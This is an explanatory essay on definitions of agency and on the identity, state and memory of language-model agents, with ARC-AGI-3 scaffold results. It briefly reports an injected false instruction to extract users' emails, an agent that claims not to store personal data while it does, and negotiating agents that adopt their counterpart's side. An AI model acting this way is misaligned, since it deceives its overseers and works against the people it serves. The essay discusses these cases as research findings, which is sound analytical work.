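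On the causal version of that theory, the reason must also produce the behaviour. A woman opens a window intentionally if her desire for fresh air, and her belief that opening the window will let some in, cause her in the right way to open it. The condition "in the right way" excludes accidents. If a guest wants to break a vase to end a dull party, and the thought makes him so nervous that the vase slips, he has not broken it intentionally.

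A causal theorist therefore has to examine a machine's internal states. The chess program contains a record of the board and a set of scores, and both help to cause its moves. The thermostat contains a temperature reading and a setting. Philosophers disagree about whether such states could ever amount to beliefs and desires, although the chess program's states are at least richer than the thermostat's.

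The philosopher Michael Bratman emphasizes lasting plans. According to *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), people make partial plans that settle questions about the future and shape their later thinking. Someone who has decided to fly to Boston on Tuesday has to find a flight, turns down a Tuesday meeting elsewhere, and does not reconsider the trip every morning. Rational plans should be consistent with one another, include the necessary means, and remain reasonably stable.

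*Plans and resource-bounded practical reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) presents a design for an artificial agent that represents its beliefs, desires and intentions separately. Such designs are now known as BDI architectures. A major role of the agent's plans is to limit how much more reasoning it has to do, since no agent has time to think everything through again.

The chess program fails Bratman's test. It may prepare an attack on move 20 and abandon it on move 21 because another line scores a hundredth of a pawn higher. Its play can still look purposeful over a whole game, since the same scoring rule tends to favour similar moves from turn to turn. A programmer could make it pass by having it store a plan and drop it only for a good reason.

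### Comparing "agent" with "device"

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. A device description gives a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs. An agent description names a goal and assumes that the system pursues it well, with occasional mistakes. If both kinds of description start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

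where $M_g$ is the probability that the agent descriptions together assign to the observed actions, and $M_d$ is the same for the device descriptions.

In the experiments, a triangle moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each agent description made one balloon the goal. In the device descriptions, each move depended on what was in front of the triangle and which way it had last moved, which gives 24 possible situations. A lower number in the table means the descriptions predicted the path better.

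| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches a distant balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Moves at random | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with a probability of 92% |
| Heads for one balloon, then another (goal may change) | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
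| The same path (goal may not change) | 64.5 | 92.1 | Device |

The numbers are negative natural logarithms of probabilities, so each point of difference changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7. For the direct path, the difference of nearly 7 points gives odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of "agent". The slow path gives even stronger evidence, because a device would be unlikely to reach a balloon that is so hard to get to.

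The triangle that turned towards another balloon counts as an agent only if the observer allows for changes of goal. Orseau and colleagues accept that their probability depends on what the observer already believes. Their general version weights device descriptions by their length on a reference machine, so it is partly arbitrary in the same way as universal intelligence.

They place the thermostat "on the knife edge" because the descriptions "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the room close to the setting" are about equally simple. They also discuss the network that proposed moves in the Go program AlphaGo. It can play well by merely reacting to the board, without looking ahead, but it still counts as an agent because "it wants to win at Go" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights. The chess program probably counts as an agent for the same reason, though by a smaller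 margin because its code is much shorter than AlphaGo's weights.

### What would happen if the actions had different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that observed behaviour is the wrong evidence for deciding whether something is an agent. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe behaves as if it wanted to stop the water, so Orseau and colleagues' method could misclassify it as an agent. The method also has trouble with a system that makes a single yes-or-no choice, because the description of its behaviour is already too short for naming a goal to shorten it.

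Kenton and colleagues instead count a system as an agent if it would follow a different policy if its actions had different effects. A firm would probably change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The rock would stay the same if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent by this definition.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can try to go left or right. Ice makes it slip the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. Trying to go right finds the cheese with probability

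$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$$

while trying to go left finds it with probability 0.3. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the right only a tenth of the time, the two figures swap. A mouse that knows about the change will now go left, which shows that it was choosing its direction because of the effects.

Experiments can also reveal the mouse's goal. If its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse will stop responding to changes in the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means of getting the cheese. Kenton and colleagues give an algorithm that uses such experiments to find a system's decisions and goals. Their proof that it works assumes, among other things, that every agent chooses the best policy available after each change, which real systems often fail to do.

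The thermostat is not an agent by this definition. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still turn it on when the room got cold. But its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning the same way. A trained policy that no longer changes is generally not an agent, but the training process is, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment.

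Suppose the rules of chess changed so that a capture removed the capturing piece instead of the captured one. A person could adapt after hearing the new rule. If the chess program reads the rules from a file before each game, changing the file would lead it to search for different moves, and it would pass the test. If a programmer has to rewrite the code, the programmer does the adapting, and the program passes only as part of a larger system that includes the programmer.

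*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts Kenton and colleagues' idea under the name "functional agency", and notes that AI researchers generally set looser conditions for agency than people apply to humans. The textbook by van Duijn and colleagues says an agent must actually adapt by acting, observing the effects and using that feedback to change its policy, which neither the thermostat nor the chess program does.

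### Which conditions cause the disagreement

| Definition | Thermostat | Chess program |
|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig's agent | Yes | Yes |
| Policy in a Markov decision process | Yes | Yes |
| Franklin and Graesser | Yes | Yes, if it keeps running during the game |
| Wooldridge and Jennings, weak notion | No | Only in part |
| Dennett | Barely | Yes |
| Causal theory of action | Doubtful | Disputed |
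| Bratman's planning agent | No | No |
| Orseau and colleagues | Borderline | Probably |
| Kenton and colleagues | Only with its design process | Depends on how it receives the rules |

These definitions cannot be ranked from lenient to strict. Franklin and Graesser count a thermostat as an agent but would reject a chess program that answers one request and stops. Dennett's approach gives the chess program the stronger claim, because the intentional stance is far more useful for predicting its move than for predicting what the thermostat will do.

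*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) gives each system a profile rather than a single verdict. The profile covers seven capacities that a system can have to different degrees: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room ranks low on this profile but should still count as a limited kind of agent.

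The definitions above differ mainly over five conditions: where the system's boundary lies, what state it carries forward, where its goals come from, whether its actions bring feedback, and whether it adapts. Enactive definitions, which come from biology, also require an agent to maintain itself. A system can meet some of these conditions and not others.

| Definition | Boundary | State | Goals | Action with feedback | Adaptation |
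|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig's agent | Sensors and effectors | Memory optional | An observer's performance measure | Must perceive and act | Optional; increases autonomy |
| Policy in a Markov decision process | Whatever chooses the actions | Task state contains all relevant history | Reward set by the task | Required | Not required of a fixed policy |
| Franklin and Graesser | Part of an environment; may contain other agents | Must keep running | An agenda, possibly from a designer | Actions must affect later sensing | Optional |
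| Wooldridge and Jennings, weak notion | A self-contained system | Some control over internal state | Pursued with initiative | Timely response required | Must respond to change; learning optional |
| Dennett | Whatever system the observer predicts | Beliefs, if they help prediction | Desires, if they help prediction | Behaviour must fit the beliefs and desires | Richer systems respond to more changes |
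| Causal theory of action | Whoever has the reasons | Beliefs | Desires | Reasons must cause the action | No separate requirement |
| Bratman's planning agent | One agent over time | Plans that persist | Consistent, stable intentions | Plans guide action | Plans can change, but not too easily |
| Orseau and colleagues | Assumed in advance | Record of inputs and outputs | Inferred from behaviour | Inputs and outputs at each step | Not required |
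| Kenton and colleagues | May include the process that created the system | No separate requirement | Found by experiment | Actions must have effects | Required if those effects change |

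## The argument that language-model agents are not normal agents

Every definition in the previous section assumes that an observer can pick out the system in question and recognise it again later. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that nobody can take this for granted with language-model agents. Bennett is the critic of computational dualism from the section on universal intelligence, and Elija Perrier is a researcher at the University of Technology Sydney. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

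1. Anything that counts as an agent must be identifiable, continuous, persistent and consistent.
2. Language models are stateless, random in their output, sensitive to wording, and connected to the world only through language. These properties work against the four conditions.
3. Scaffolds reduce the effects of these properties but do not remove them.
4. Language-model agents therefore meet the conditions only partly, and are not agents in the normal sense.

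Perrier and Bennett do not oppose using such systems. They want developers to measure, before, during and after deployment, how far a system meets the conditions.

### The four identity conditions

| Condition | What it requires | Main threat in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiability | An observer can tell the agent's effects on the world from those of its environment and of other agents | The agent, its surroundings and its actions all reach the model as text |
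| Continuity | It stays the same agent from step to step within a run, though it may change | A call leaves no record in the model |
| Persistence | It stays the same agent across separate runs, and small disturbances do not dissolve it | Nothing carries over by itself, and sampling can give different results from the same start |
| Consistency | Descriptions of it do not contradict each other, and its actions fit its intentions | Sampling and small changes of wording can produce contradictory answers |

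Perrier and Bennett call the conditions necessary for agency but not sufficient, since many things that are not agents also meet them. A person meets them through a body and a unified mind, a corporation through stable legal practices, and a conventional program through a fixed set of states and rules. The thermostat from the previous section meets them easily, because its casing marks its boundary and it always responds the same way to the same temperature and boiler setting.

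The coding agent that repaired a failing test is a harder case. Suppose the programmer closes the session and opens a new one the next day, with the same weights, scaffold and standing instructions but nothing from the first conversation in the prompt. Suppose instead that the scaffold reloads the old conversation and sends it to a different company's model. Each system has some claim to be the original agent, and the usual descriptions of such agents give no way to decide which claim is better.

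### What scaffolds add

Perrier and Bennett start with a bare model that has no conversation history. The only evidence of an agent is one prompt and one reply, and nothing in that text distinguishes the agent from the model, the user's instructions or the scene the text describes. Adding the history makes the replies more coherent, but whoever shortens or edits it controls what the agent appears to remember.

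External memory makes it hard to count agents, because two agents can share a model and read from overlapping stores, and one agent can switch stores mid-task. Tools are more helpful for telling agents apart, because each tool call leaves a structured record that an observer can trace. But several agents may share the same tools, and if an agent writes new tools for itself, it is unclear whether they belong to the agent or to its environment. Planning modules also store plans as text, so one contradictory line can derail everything that follows.

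Natangelo (2025) draws a stronger conclusion in *The Narrative Continuity Test*. The paper lists five requirements for remaining the same conversational partner over time, including lasting goals and retained corrections, and argues that a stateless model cannot meet them at any scale. The framework is conceptual and includes no measurements, so it supports the third premise only by argument.

Perrier and Bennett also conjecture that the instability comes from a trade-off with versatility. A more rigid system is easier to identify and more consistent, but it can do less. They compare this with the bias-variance trade-off in statistics, where a simple model gives steady but possibly crude estimates and a flexible one fits more patterns but changes more with the data. They do not prove the conjecture, and they propose it only for language models and the agents built on them. It could not hold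 for all agents, since people are both versatile and easy to recognise from one day to the next.

### Two objections and the replies

One objection is that other agents have the same faults. A model's weights also preserve information much as a memory does, and its answers are usually sensible and consistent. Perrier and Bennett reply that researchers cannot reliably locate particular memories in the weights, that the information may be false, and that a small change to the prompt can disrupt an answer that seemed reliable. The point about location would also count against people, because nobody can normally read a particular memory off a person's brain. The point about prompts is stronger, although how strong depends on how often such disruptions happen in practice.

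The other objection is that only function matters. People and corporations change a great deal without ceasing to be agents, so a system that does its job doesn't need a clearly defined identity. Perrier and Bennett accept that the size of the problem is largely an empirical question and that it may not matter in some uses, but they expect it to matter in complex, high-stakes planning. They add that a person remains the same person however others describe them, whereas a new description in the prompt can change what a language-model agent does.

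### Turning the conditions into measurements

In July 2025 the same researchers proposed a way to answer the empirical question. *Agent Identity Evals* (Perrier and Bennett, 2025) defines five scores from 0 to 1, one for each of the four conditions and one for recovery after a disturbance.

To measure identifiability, an evaluator starts the agent $N$ times from the same prompt and asks it each time who it is:

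$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{\max_r n_r}{N}$$

Here $r$ is one of the descriptions the evaluator expects, and $n_r$ is the number of answers that match it. An answer matches if its distance from $r$, on some measure of how much two texts differ, is within a set limit. If seven of ten answers match the best-fitting description, the score is 0.7.

Continuity is the share of questions about earlier parts of a session that the agent answers correctly. For example, the evaluator might assign the agent the number 2934 and ask for it three turns later. Consistency is the share of pairs of answers that agree when the evaluator asks the same question in different words. One differing answer can lower this share a lot. If the evaluator uses three wordings and one answer differs from the other two, only one of the three pairs agrees.

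For persistence, the agent describes its identity and goals in each of several sessions. The score is

$$\mathcal{P} = 1 - \frac{\bar{d}}{d_{\max}}$$

where $\bar{d}$ is the average distance between the descriptions from one session and the next, and $d_{\max}$ is the largest distance between any two of the descriptions. A tiny number added to $d_{\max}$ prevents division by zero. Suppose there are three sessions. The distance is 0.1 between the first two descriptions, 0.3 between the last two, and 0.4 between the first and the last. The average from one session to the next is 0.2, so the score is

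$$\mathcal{P} = 1 - \frac{0.2}{0.4} = 0.5$$

The formula's weakness is that it divides by the largest distance among the same sessions, so descriptions that differed by only a hundredth as much would also score 0.5. With just two sessions, it divides the only distance by itself, so the score is close to 0 if the descriptions differ noticeably and 1 if they are identical.

For recovery, the evaluator records the agent's normal answer to a question, disturbs the agent, and then applies $k$ corrections:

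$$R_k = 1 - \frac{b_k}{a}$$

Here $a$ is how far the disturbance moved the answer from normal, again with a tiny number added, and $b_k$ is how far from normal the answer remains after the corrections. A negative result counts as 0. In one of the paper's scenarios, a privacy assistant receives a false instruction to extract all users' email addresses for a marketing campaign. If the instruction moves its answer a distance of 0.5 from normal and the corrections reduce that distance to 0.1, recovery is 0.8.

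### The experiments with GPT-4o-mini

Perrier and Bennett ran five experiments with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, as the agent. Each experiment centred on one of the measures, but they calculated all five scores each time.

| Focus of the experiment | Identifiability | Continuity | Consistency | Persistence | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiability | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
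| Continuity | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Consistency | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Persistence | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Recovery | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The agent never matched its assigned name and role closely enough to score on identifiability. Perrier and Bennett say that this does not show a total lack of identity, because the matching rule is strict and a looser one could give a different result. Their more detailed tracking supports this. By the sixth turn of the first experiment, the agent's descriptions of its role and version had moved well away from the original, but its main directive and catchphrase had hardly changed.

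In further tests, the agent also had to plan. It received a goal, a set of named tools and an empty outline, and filled in the outline over several turns while GPT-3.5 Turbo inserted irrelevant text. Its plans usually had the right structure, and were good when it had tools or had received a strong correction after a disturbance. It scored only moderately on choosing and describing tools, often between 0.4 and 0.7. The agent sometimes planned well even when its identifiability was low.

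An agent that could retrieve notes from an earlier session planned worse than one without notes, although both had perfect persistence scores. The persistence score therefore did not predict how well an agent would use the information it kept.

These results are weak evidence about agents in general. GPT-4o-mini is far less capable than current models, and it wrote the agent's profile and graded the plans. The paper describes 30 to 50 trials for each condition, but every score in the table is 0 or 1, which hides any variation between trials. The discussion does not always match the table. For example, it cites the persistence experiment as a case of perfect recovery, but the table lists 0.

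More fundamentally, the identifiability score depends on whether the agent describes itself as expected, not on whether an observer can distinguish it from its surroundings by its effects, which is what the identifiability condition is about. A chess program that cannot answer questions would fail the test completely, even though Perrier and Bennett regard conventional programs as clearly identifiable agents.

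### Reciting an identity and acting on it

In *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, Perrier and Bennett (2026) address part of this problem by examining the scaffold. They divide an agent's identity into ingredients, such as its name, its role and a safety rule, and ask which ones are active at each step. An ingredient is active if it is somewhere it can affect the next call to the model. For example, a safety rule is inactive if it is in a database that the scaffold has not searched.

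Suppose only the name is in the prompt at the first step, only the role at the second and only the safety rule at the third. Every ingredient has appeared by the end, so the agent could answer a question about each if asked at the right step. But it never made a decision with all three in the prompt. The paper measures this difference with two scores. Weak persistence is the share of periods in which every ingredient appears at some point, and strong persistence is the share in which all of them appear together in at least one step. In the example, weak persistence is 1 and strong persistence is 0.

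Three simple theorems follow from these definitions:

- Retrieving documents can raise weak persistence and lower strong persistence, because a long document may push part of the agent's identity out of the context window.
- If the scaffold can never hold all the ingredients at once, strong persistence is 0 whatever else it does.
- Corrections in the prompt can restore only the ingredients that prompts control. If a disturbance changed four ingredients and prompts can reach one of them, recovery cannot exceed a quarter.

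An agent can also say the right thing about itself while its software does something else. In one of the paper's examples, the agent says it never stores personal data, even though its memory module is still writing conversations to disk.

The paper contains no measurements. Its main warning also applies less to scaffolds that, like Codex, repeat the complete standing instructions in every call. If those instructions include the name, role and safety rule, all three are present together at every decision, though the model may still not follow them. The paper recommends fixed blocks of instructions like these.

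### Identity tests on newer models

In *Identity Is More Than Recall*, Zhao and Zhao (2026) tested how knowing an identity differs from expressing it in three GPT-5.6 models. They wrote 16 artificial profiles, each with a name, a mission, a way to address a collaborator, and a "direct parent", which is the identity it descends from. Each agent loaded its profile from a private file at the start of every conversation.

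The agent named the right parent in all 48 combinations of profile and model when asked which identity came immediately before its own. But when asked for four sentences about who it was, where it came from, what it was there to do and how it addressed its collaborator, it named the parent in only 1 of the 48. It gave its own assigned name in 14, and in 39 it gave the label of the software it ran in.

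The omission depended heavily on the question. In a follow-up with eight profiles and one of the models, none of the answers to the original question included the name, parent and form of address, but seven did when the request listed the wanted items. The original question did not explicitly ask for a parent, and many people would describe where they come from without naming their mother. The result shows that a single open question is a poor test of what an agent retains, and is weaker evidence that the agent lacks a stable identity.

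The benchmark also tested whether agents acted on their profiles, for example by choosing between lawful actions according to the values listed there. Average scores ranged from about 56 to 83 percent, depending on the model and the set of profiles. These scores also depend on the judge. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 gave the same grade to only 48 percent of the answers they both marked, and the overall average Claude gave was 12.5 points lower. The counts of names and parents do not depend on a judge, because they required only a search for the exact words.

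In *The Situated Identity Test*, He and Yu (2026) propose a different test, which checks whether an agent's account of its past belongs to the right history. They imagine two software engineers called Mara with the same public profile. One spent her twenties in Seattle and has never visited Asia, while the other lived in Kyoto for three years. An agent that has only the shared profile gives the same answer for both to a question about a favourite tea shop in Kyoto, so it can be right about at most one of them. With $m$ such histories, its average success cannot exceed $1/m$. In a small pilot with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, agents with only a profile scored 0 percent at telling the histories apart, and those with access to a recorded history scored between 87.5 and 100 percent. Stored records therefore made a large difference, at least for answering questions about them.

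Long tasks can also change an agent's manner. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) paused copies of real coding sessions and asked unrelated questions, such as which programming language the model liked best. A model that would normally disclaim any preference might answer "Python". Compared with answers given after meaningless text of the same length, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower on a 0-to-3 scale of how closely they kept to the usual assistant style. The change appeared early and did not build up steadily, and one short reminder reversed it in nearly every model tested. When the models continued the same coding task, the real history made their tool calls more accurate, probably because it contained useful information.

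In February 2026, a personal agent called Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, began to speak of Paul as someone else after a series of automatic status checks. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) traced this failure to an error in the scaffold, which supplied Paul's description only when a session began. The agent failed in 37 of 40 test sessions when the description was not in every turn, and in none of 20 when it was. Putting the description back made the agent speak as Paul again in all 20 sessions where this was tested.

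The change could go unnoticed in ordinary conversation. After a user objected, some agents resumed normal conversation, but only 1 of 18 then identified itself primarily as Paul, compared with all 17 that had kept the description throughout. *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026) proposes spreading an agent's identity over several stores so that losing one does less damage. Paul's case supports the claim that such an identity depends on the scaffold, but it also shows that a scaffold can make the identity very stable, so the third premise is less damaging in practice than it first appears.

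### No agent, or an unreliable one

If the four conditions are necessary, a system that completely failed one of them would not be an agent. But Perrier and Bennett conclude only that language-model agents meet them in part. To show that these systems are not agents, they would need to say how fully an agent must meet each condition, and they set no minimum. They also treat agency as a matter of degree. Their premises therefore support the claim that these systems are unusual and less dependable agents, but not the claim that they are not agents.

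Persistence, meaning that the system running today is the same one that ran yesterday, is the least convincing requirement for agency. If the system is not the same, there may have been two agents in succession, and each could have pursued a goal while it lasted. Continuity matters more because pursuing a goal usually takes several steps. The coding agent had enough continuity to use the results of its first two calls in the repair.

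An observer may fail to identify an agent because they can't tell which agent is acting or because they can't tell where the agent ends. The first kind of confusion does not show that no agent is acting, since identical twins are two agents even if an observer can't tell them apart. The second is more serious, but there may be several reasonable boundaries. Franklin and Graesser found this with Sumpy, whose parts and whole all counted as agents.

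On some definitions, a system that behaves too inconsistently is not an agent. On Dennett's account, a system has goals only if attributing them to it predicts what it does. A system that occasionally contradicts itself can meet this condition, because most of those predictions still hold, but a system whose behaviour fitted no goal better than chance would have no goals. Bratman's definition is stricter because it requires plans that stay reasonably stable. By contrast, a policy in a Markov decision process may be random and need not persist beyond the task. Perrier and Bennett's claim that language-model agents struggle to meet any definition of agency is therefore too broad.

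The relevant evidence is how steadily a system acts, but much of the identity research measures how it describes itself. One can change while the other stays steady. In the coding sessions that Ding and colleagues studied, the models' manner changed while their tool calls improved, and GPT-6 Astra acted steadily enough to complete nearly all of ARC-AGI-3. Both can also fail at once. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues studied more than 2,500 conversations between agents and found cases in which an agent dropped its assigned role and mirrored its partner, which undermined its objective. For example, an agent that was supposed to bargain for a buyer could not do its job if it started to argue for the seller.

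An unstable identity matters most when people have to decide whether to trust an agent again. In *Dissociative Identity*, Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) build on Perrier and Bennett's work to argue that reputation systems will not work for language-model agents. A good rating is weak evidence of future behaviour if the operator can change the model, prompt or memory behind the same name, and an operator who can replace the agent at almost no cost has little reason to fear a bad one. They recommend using rules and monitoring to constrain agents as they act, instead of rating them afterwards. Their argument applies even if these systems are agents, because it requires only that an agent's behaviour may change while its name stays the same.

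## Whether a language-model agent has memory and state

An agent that pursues a goal over several steps needs a record of earlier steps, but a language model keeps none. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* calls language models "memory-less functions" because nothing inside the model changes from one call to the next. A chatbot seems to remember a conversation because its software includes the earlier messages in each new prompt.

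Perrier and Bennett (2025) argue in *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* that these agents are abnormal because a language model in use does not move from one state to another, as a classical agent does when it acts. They deny that an external memory supplies these transitions, because the model "simply ingests more data as part of each query". Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, also describe language models as stateless, but say that language agents can store information and use it over many steps.

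### The agent as a state machine

Most of the disagreement disappears if the state belongs to the whole system and not to the model alone. Let $s_t$ be all the text that the scaffold holds at step $t$, and let $o_t$ be the latest observation. One step of the agent consists of three operations:

$$x_t = C(s_t, o_t) \qquad y_t \sim p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid x_t) \qquad s_{t+1} = U(s_t, o_t, y_t)$$

The scaffold uses a rule $C$ to build the prompt $x_t$. The model, whose weights are $\theta$, samples the output $y_t$. The scaffold then uses a rule $U$ to produce the new state. If $a_t$ is the action contained in the output, the three operations add up to a single transition,

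$$(s_t, o_t) \longrightarrow (a_t, s_{t+1})$$

A language-model agent is an ordinary state machine, in which the current state and input lead to an output and a new state. Sampling makes this transition partly random.

In the test-repair example from the first section, $U$ appends new text to the old. Before call 2, the state contains the standing instructions, the programmer's request and the command that ran the test. The observation is the error report, and the model outputs a command to display the program file. The new state is the old one followed by the report and this new command. If the state were empty, the error report alone would not be enough to determine what the programmer wanted.

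Engineers already describe agents in terms of state. *RefactorBench* (2025), a test of agents that edit code, calls an agent stateful when it depends on past actions and observations. In *StateFlow* (2024), a designer writes out the stages of a task as a state machine, with different instructions for the model at each stage and a rule for moving between stages.

Viriyasuthee (2026), in *Computability of Agentic Systems*, works out what such machines can compute. A language model with a limited context window and no randomness is equivalent to a finite state machine, because only a finite number of texts fit in the window. That number can still be enormous. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 200,000 tokens, a full window could hold any of

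$$100{,}000^{200{,}000} = 10^{1{,}000{,}000}$$

different texts. The model does not lack possible states, but the scaffold has to get the right text into the window.

Unlimited external storage removes the theoretical limit. Viriyasuthee proves that an agent function with no memory of its own can do any computation that a Turing machine can, even if it sees only a small part of its notes at a time. The proof turns each square of the Turing machine's tape into a note containing a symbol, a label for the machine's state and a direction. The function reads the current note and its neighbours. The directions show which neighbour it visited last, and that neighbour contains the machine's current state, so the function doesn't have to remember anything between steps. It then writes the next symbol and state into the current note and moves left or right.

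The theorem shows that a suitable function exists, but it does not guarantee that a trained language model would update thousands of notes without a mistake. The result also depends on the design of the scaffold. If the agent can divide a task into only a limited number of subtasks at each point and cannot revise its earlier results, it is only as powerful as a pushdown automaton. This is a machine that stores records in a stack and can read only the top one. Viriyasuthee puts ReAct, a common design that alternates reasoning with tool use, in this weaker class.

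### What the state machine leaves open

The formal reply shows that a language-model agent can have state, but not that the state will be useful. $U$ may fail to save an observation or delete it later to make room. $C$ may leave a saved note out of the prompt. Even if the note reaches the model, the output may hardly depend on it. Perrier and Bennett emphasise this last problem, which they say can arise when the prompt contains a lot of other text.

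A system's state has to affect what the system does, so a stored note that never affects the output is not part of the agent's state. Forgetting or ignoring some notes can make an agent unreliable, but it does not show that the agent has no state, since people also forget appointments and ignore notes on the fridge.

In the transition above, the weights $\theta$ have no time subscript because they are fixed, so the rule for using the record stays the same however long the record becomes. An agent with a fixed rule can still learn. AIXI, the ideal agent in Hutter's theory, follows one fixed rule and learns because that rule takes the whole history as input. In practice, a language-model agent's learning is limited because whatever it learns must fit in the record and reach the prompt, and the model must be able to use it by reading.

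### Kinds of memory

CoALA, a 2023 framework by Sumers and colleagues, classifies the information an agent can carry forward. It draws on Soar, a classical architecture in which rules read and rewrite a working memory. Soar stores its goals and recent perceptions as symbols in that memory, much as a language-model agent stores them as text in its record. Perrier and Bennett dismiss the text as "textual placeholders of state", but they do not explain why stored symbols should count as state when stored text does not.

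CoALA has four kinds of memory:

- **Working memory** holds what the agent needs for its current decision, such as its goals, recent observations and intermediate reasoning. It lasts from call to call, and the scaffold builds each prompt from part of it.
- **Episodic memory** holds past experiences, such as the moves in an earlier game.
- **Semantic memory** holds facts about the world and the agent. An agent called Reflexion, for example, reviewed its failed attempts at household tasks and saved conclusions such as "there is no dishwasher in kitchen".
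- **Procedural memory** holds knowledge of how to act, partly in the model's weights and partly in the agent's code. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, saves programs for new skills and loads them when they are relevant.

Sumers and colleagues consider procedural memory by far the riskiest kind to change, because a change can introduce bugs or let the agent subvert its designers' intentions. They class the language model's weights as procedural memory, although the weights also contain many facts.

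In practice, a scaffold's designer has to decide where to keep information, and each place has its own weaknesses.

| Place | Closest kind in CoALA | How it affects a call | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | Working memory | The model reads it directly | Space is limited, and the model may overlook things |
| Retrieved notes | Episodic or semantic memory | The scaffold finds them and copies them into the prompt | The search may miss the right note or return an outdated one |
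| Summaries | Working memory, condensed from past episodes | They replace part of the history | They may omit or distort something important |
| Weights | Procedural memory | They influence every output | Updates are costly and can damage other skills |

An agent that stores memories needs a rule for choosing which ones to retrieve. Generative Agents, a simulation of characters in a small town, ranked each character's memories by how recent, important and relevant they were.

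*The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) calls CoALA the standard reference on agent memory but criticises it for not giving facts and experiences separate update rules. A finding about how well a training method works should remain until better evidence replaces it, whereas the memory that a user corrected the agent yesterday should fade unless it becomes part of a lasting pattern. In the state machine, a single update rule $U$ for both will either keep too many old experiences or forget too many facts.

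### Truncation and compaction

A long task eventually produces more text than the context window can hold. *The Pensieve Paradigm* (2026), a paper on models that manage their own context, notes that the usual design keeps every action and observation, so performance suffers as the window fills. The scaffold therefore needs a way to shorten this record.

Truncation deletes the oldest text, whereas compaction, which Codex uses, shortens the history in a way meant to keep what the agent still needs. Suppose an agent playing a game discovers on move 5 that a lever opens a gate, and needs to open the gate again on move 300. If the scaffold has truncated the history, the agent has to rediscover what the lever does. Compaction can instead replace many screens of play with one line, "the lever at top left opens the gate".

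The line will survive only if the summary includes it, and the lever may not have looked important when the summary was written. The summary may also list the wrong lever, and if the scaffold has deleted the original history, the agent can correct the mistake only by testing the lever again.

On ARC-AGI-3, message histories grow quickly because each game screen has 4,096 cells. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official scaffold deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Even at one character per cell, this limit leaves room for at most 42 screens.

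### The same weights with different records

The best evidence about what stored information contributes comes from ARC-AGI-3, because OpenAI and ARC Prize have both run the same model with different scaffolds. The scaffolds differed mainly in what information they kept from one action to the next.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games. The model scored 13.3 percent with the official scaffold and 38.3 percent with OpenAI's own, which used about a sixth as many output tokens. (Sol's 7.8 percent on the leaderboard comes from private games, so 13.3 percent is the right figure to compare with 38.3.)

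The official scaffold discarded Sol's hidden reasoning after every action. Sol's context still included its recent moves and the brief notes accompanying them, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. OpenAI's scaffold kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of truncation. Sol then spent less time reasoning before each action and followed more coherent strategies. It solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the leaderboard had solved more than the first.

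In September, ARC Prize ran a similar comparison with GPT-6 Astra on private games. Astra's best score was 62.7 percent with the standard scaffold and 99.9 percent with the provider scaffold, which has the same two features as OpenAI's. The two scores come from different reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts. The table gives the score and cost at each setting.

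| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider scaffold | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 | 35.9 points |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 | 39.1 points |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 | 45.1 points |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 | 59.8 points |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 | 80.5 points |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 | 61.5 points |

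Reasoning effort made a difference of up to 45 points with the standard scaffold but only about 3 points with the provider scaffold. As TNW observed, Astra did better with no reasoning effort and the provider scaffold than with maximum effort and the standard one. A likely explanation is that a model without its earlier reasoning can partly compensate by reasoning more on each turn, while a model that keeps its earlier reasoning has less to work out. Astra's savings with the provider scaffold are consistent with this. It used 49 percent fewer tokens on the 167 combinations of game and reasoning effort that it solved with both scaffolds, and it was about 3.7 times as fast over all the runs.

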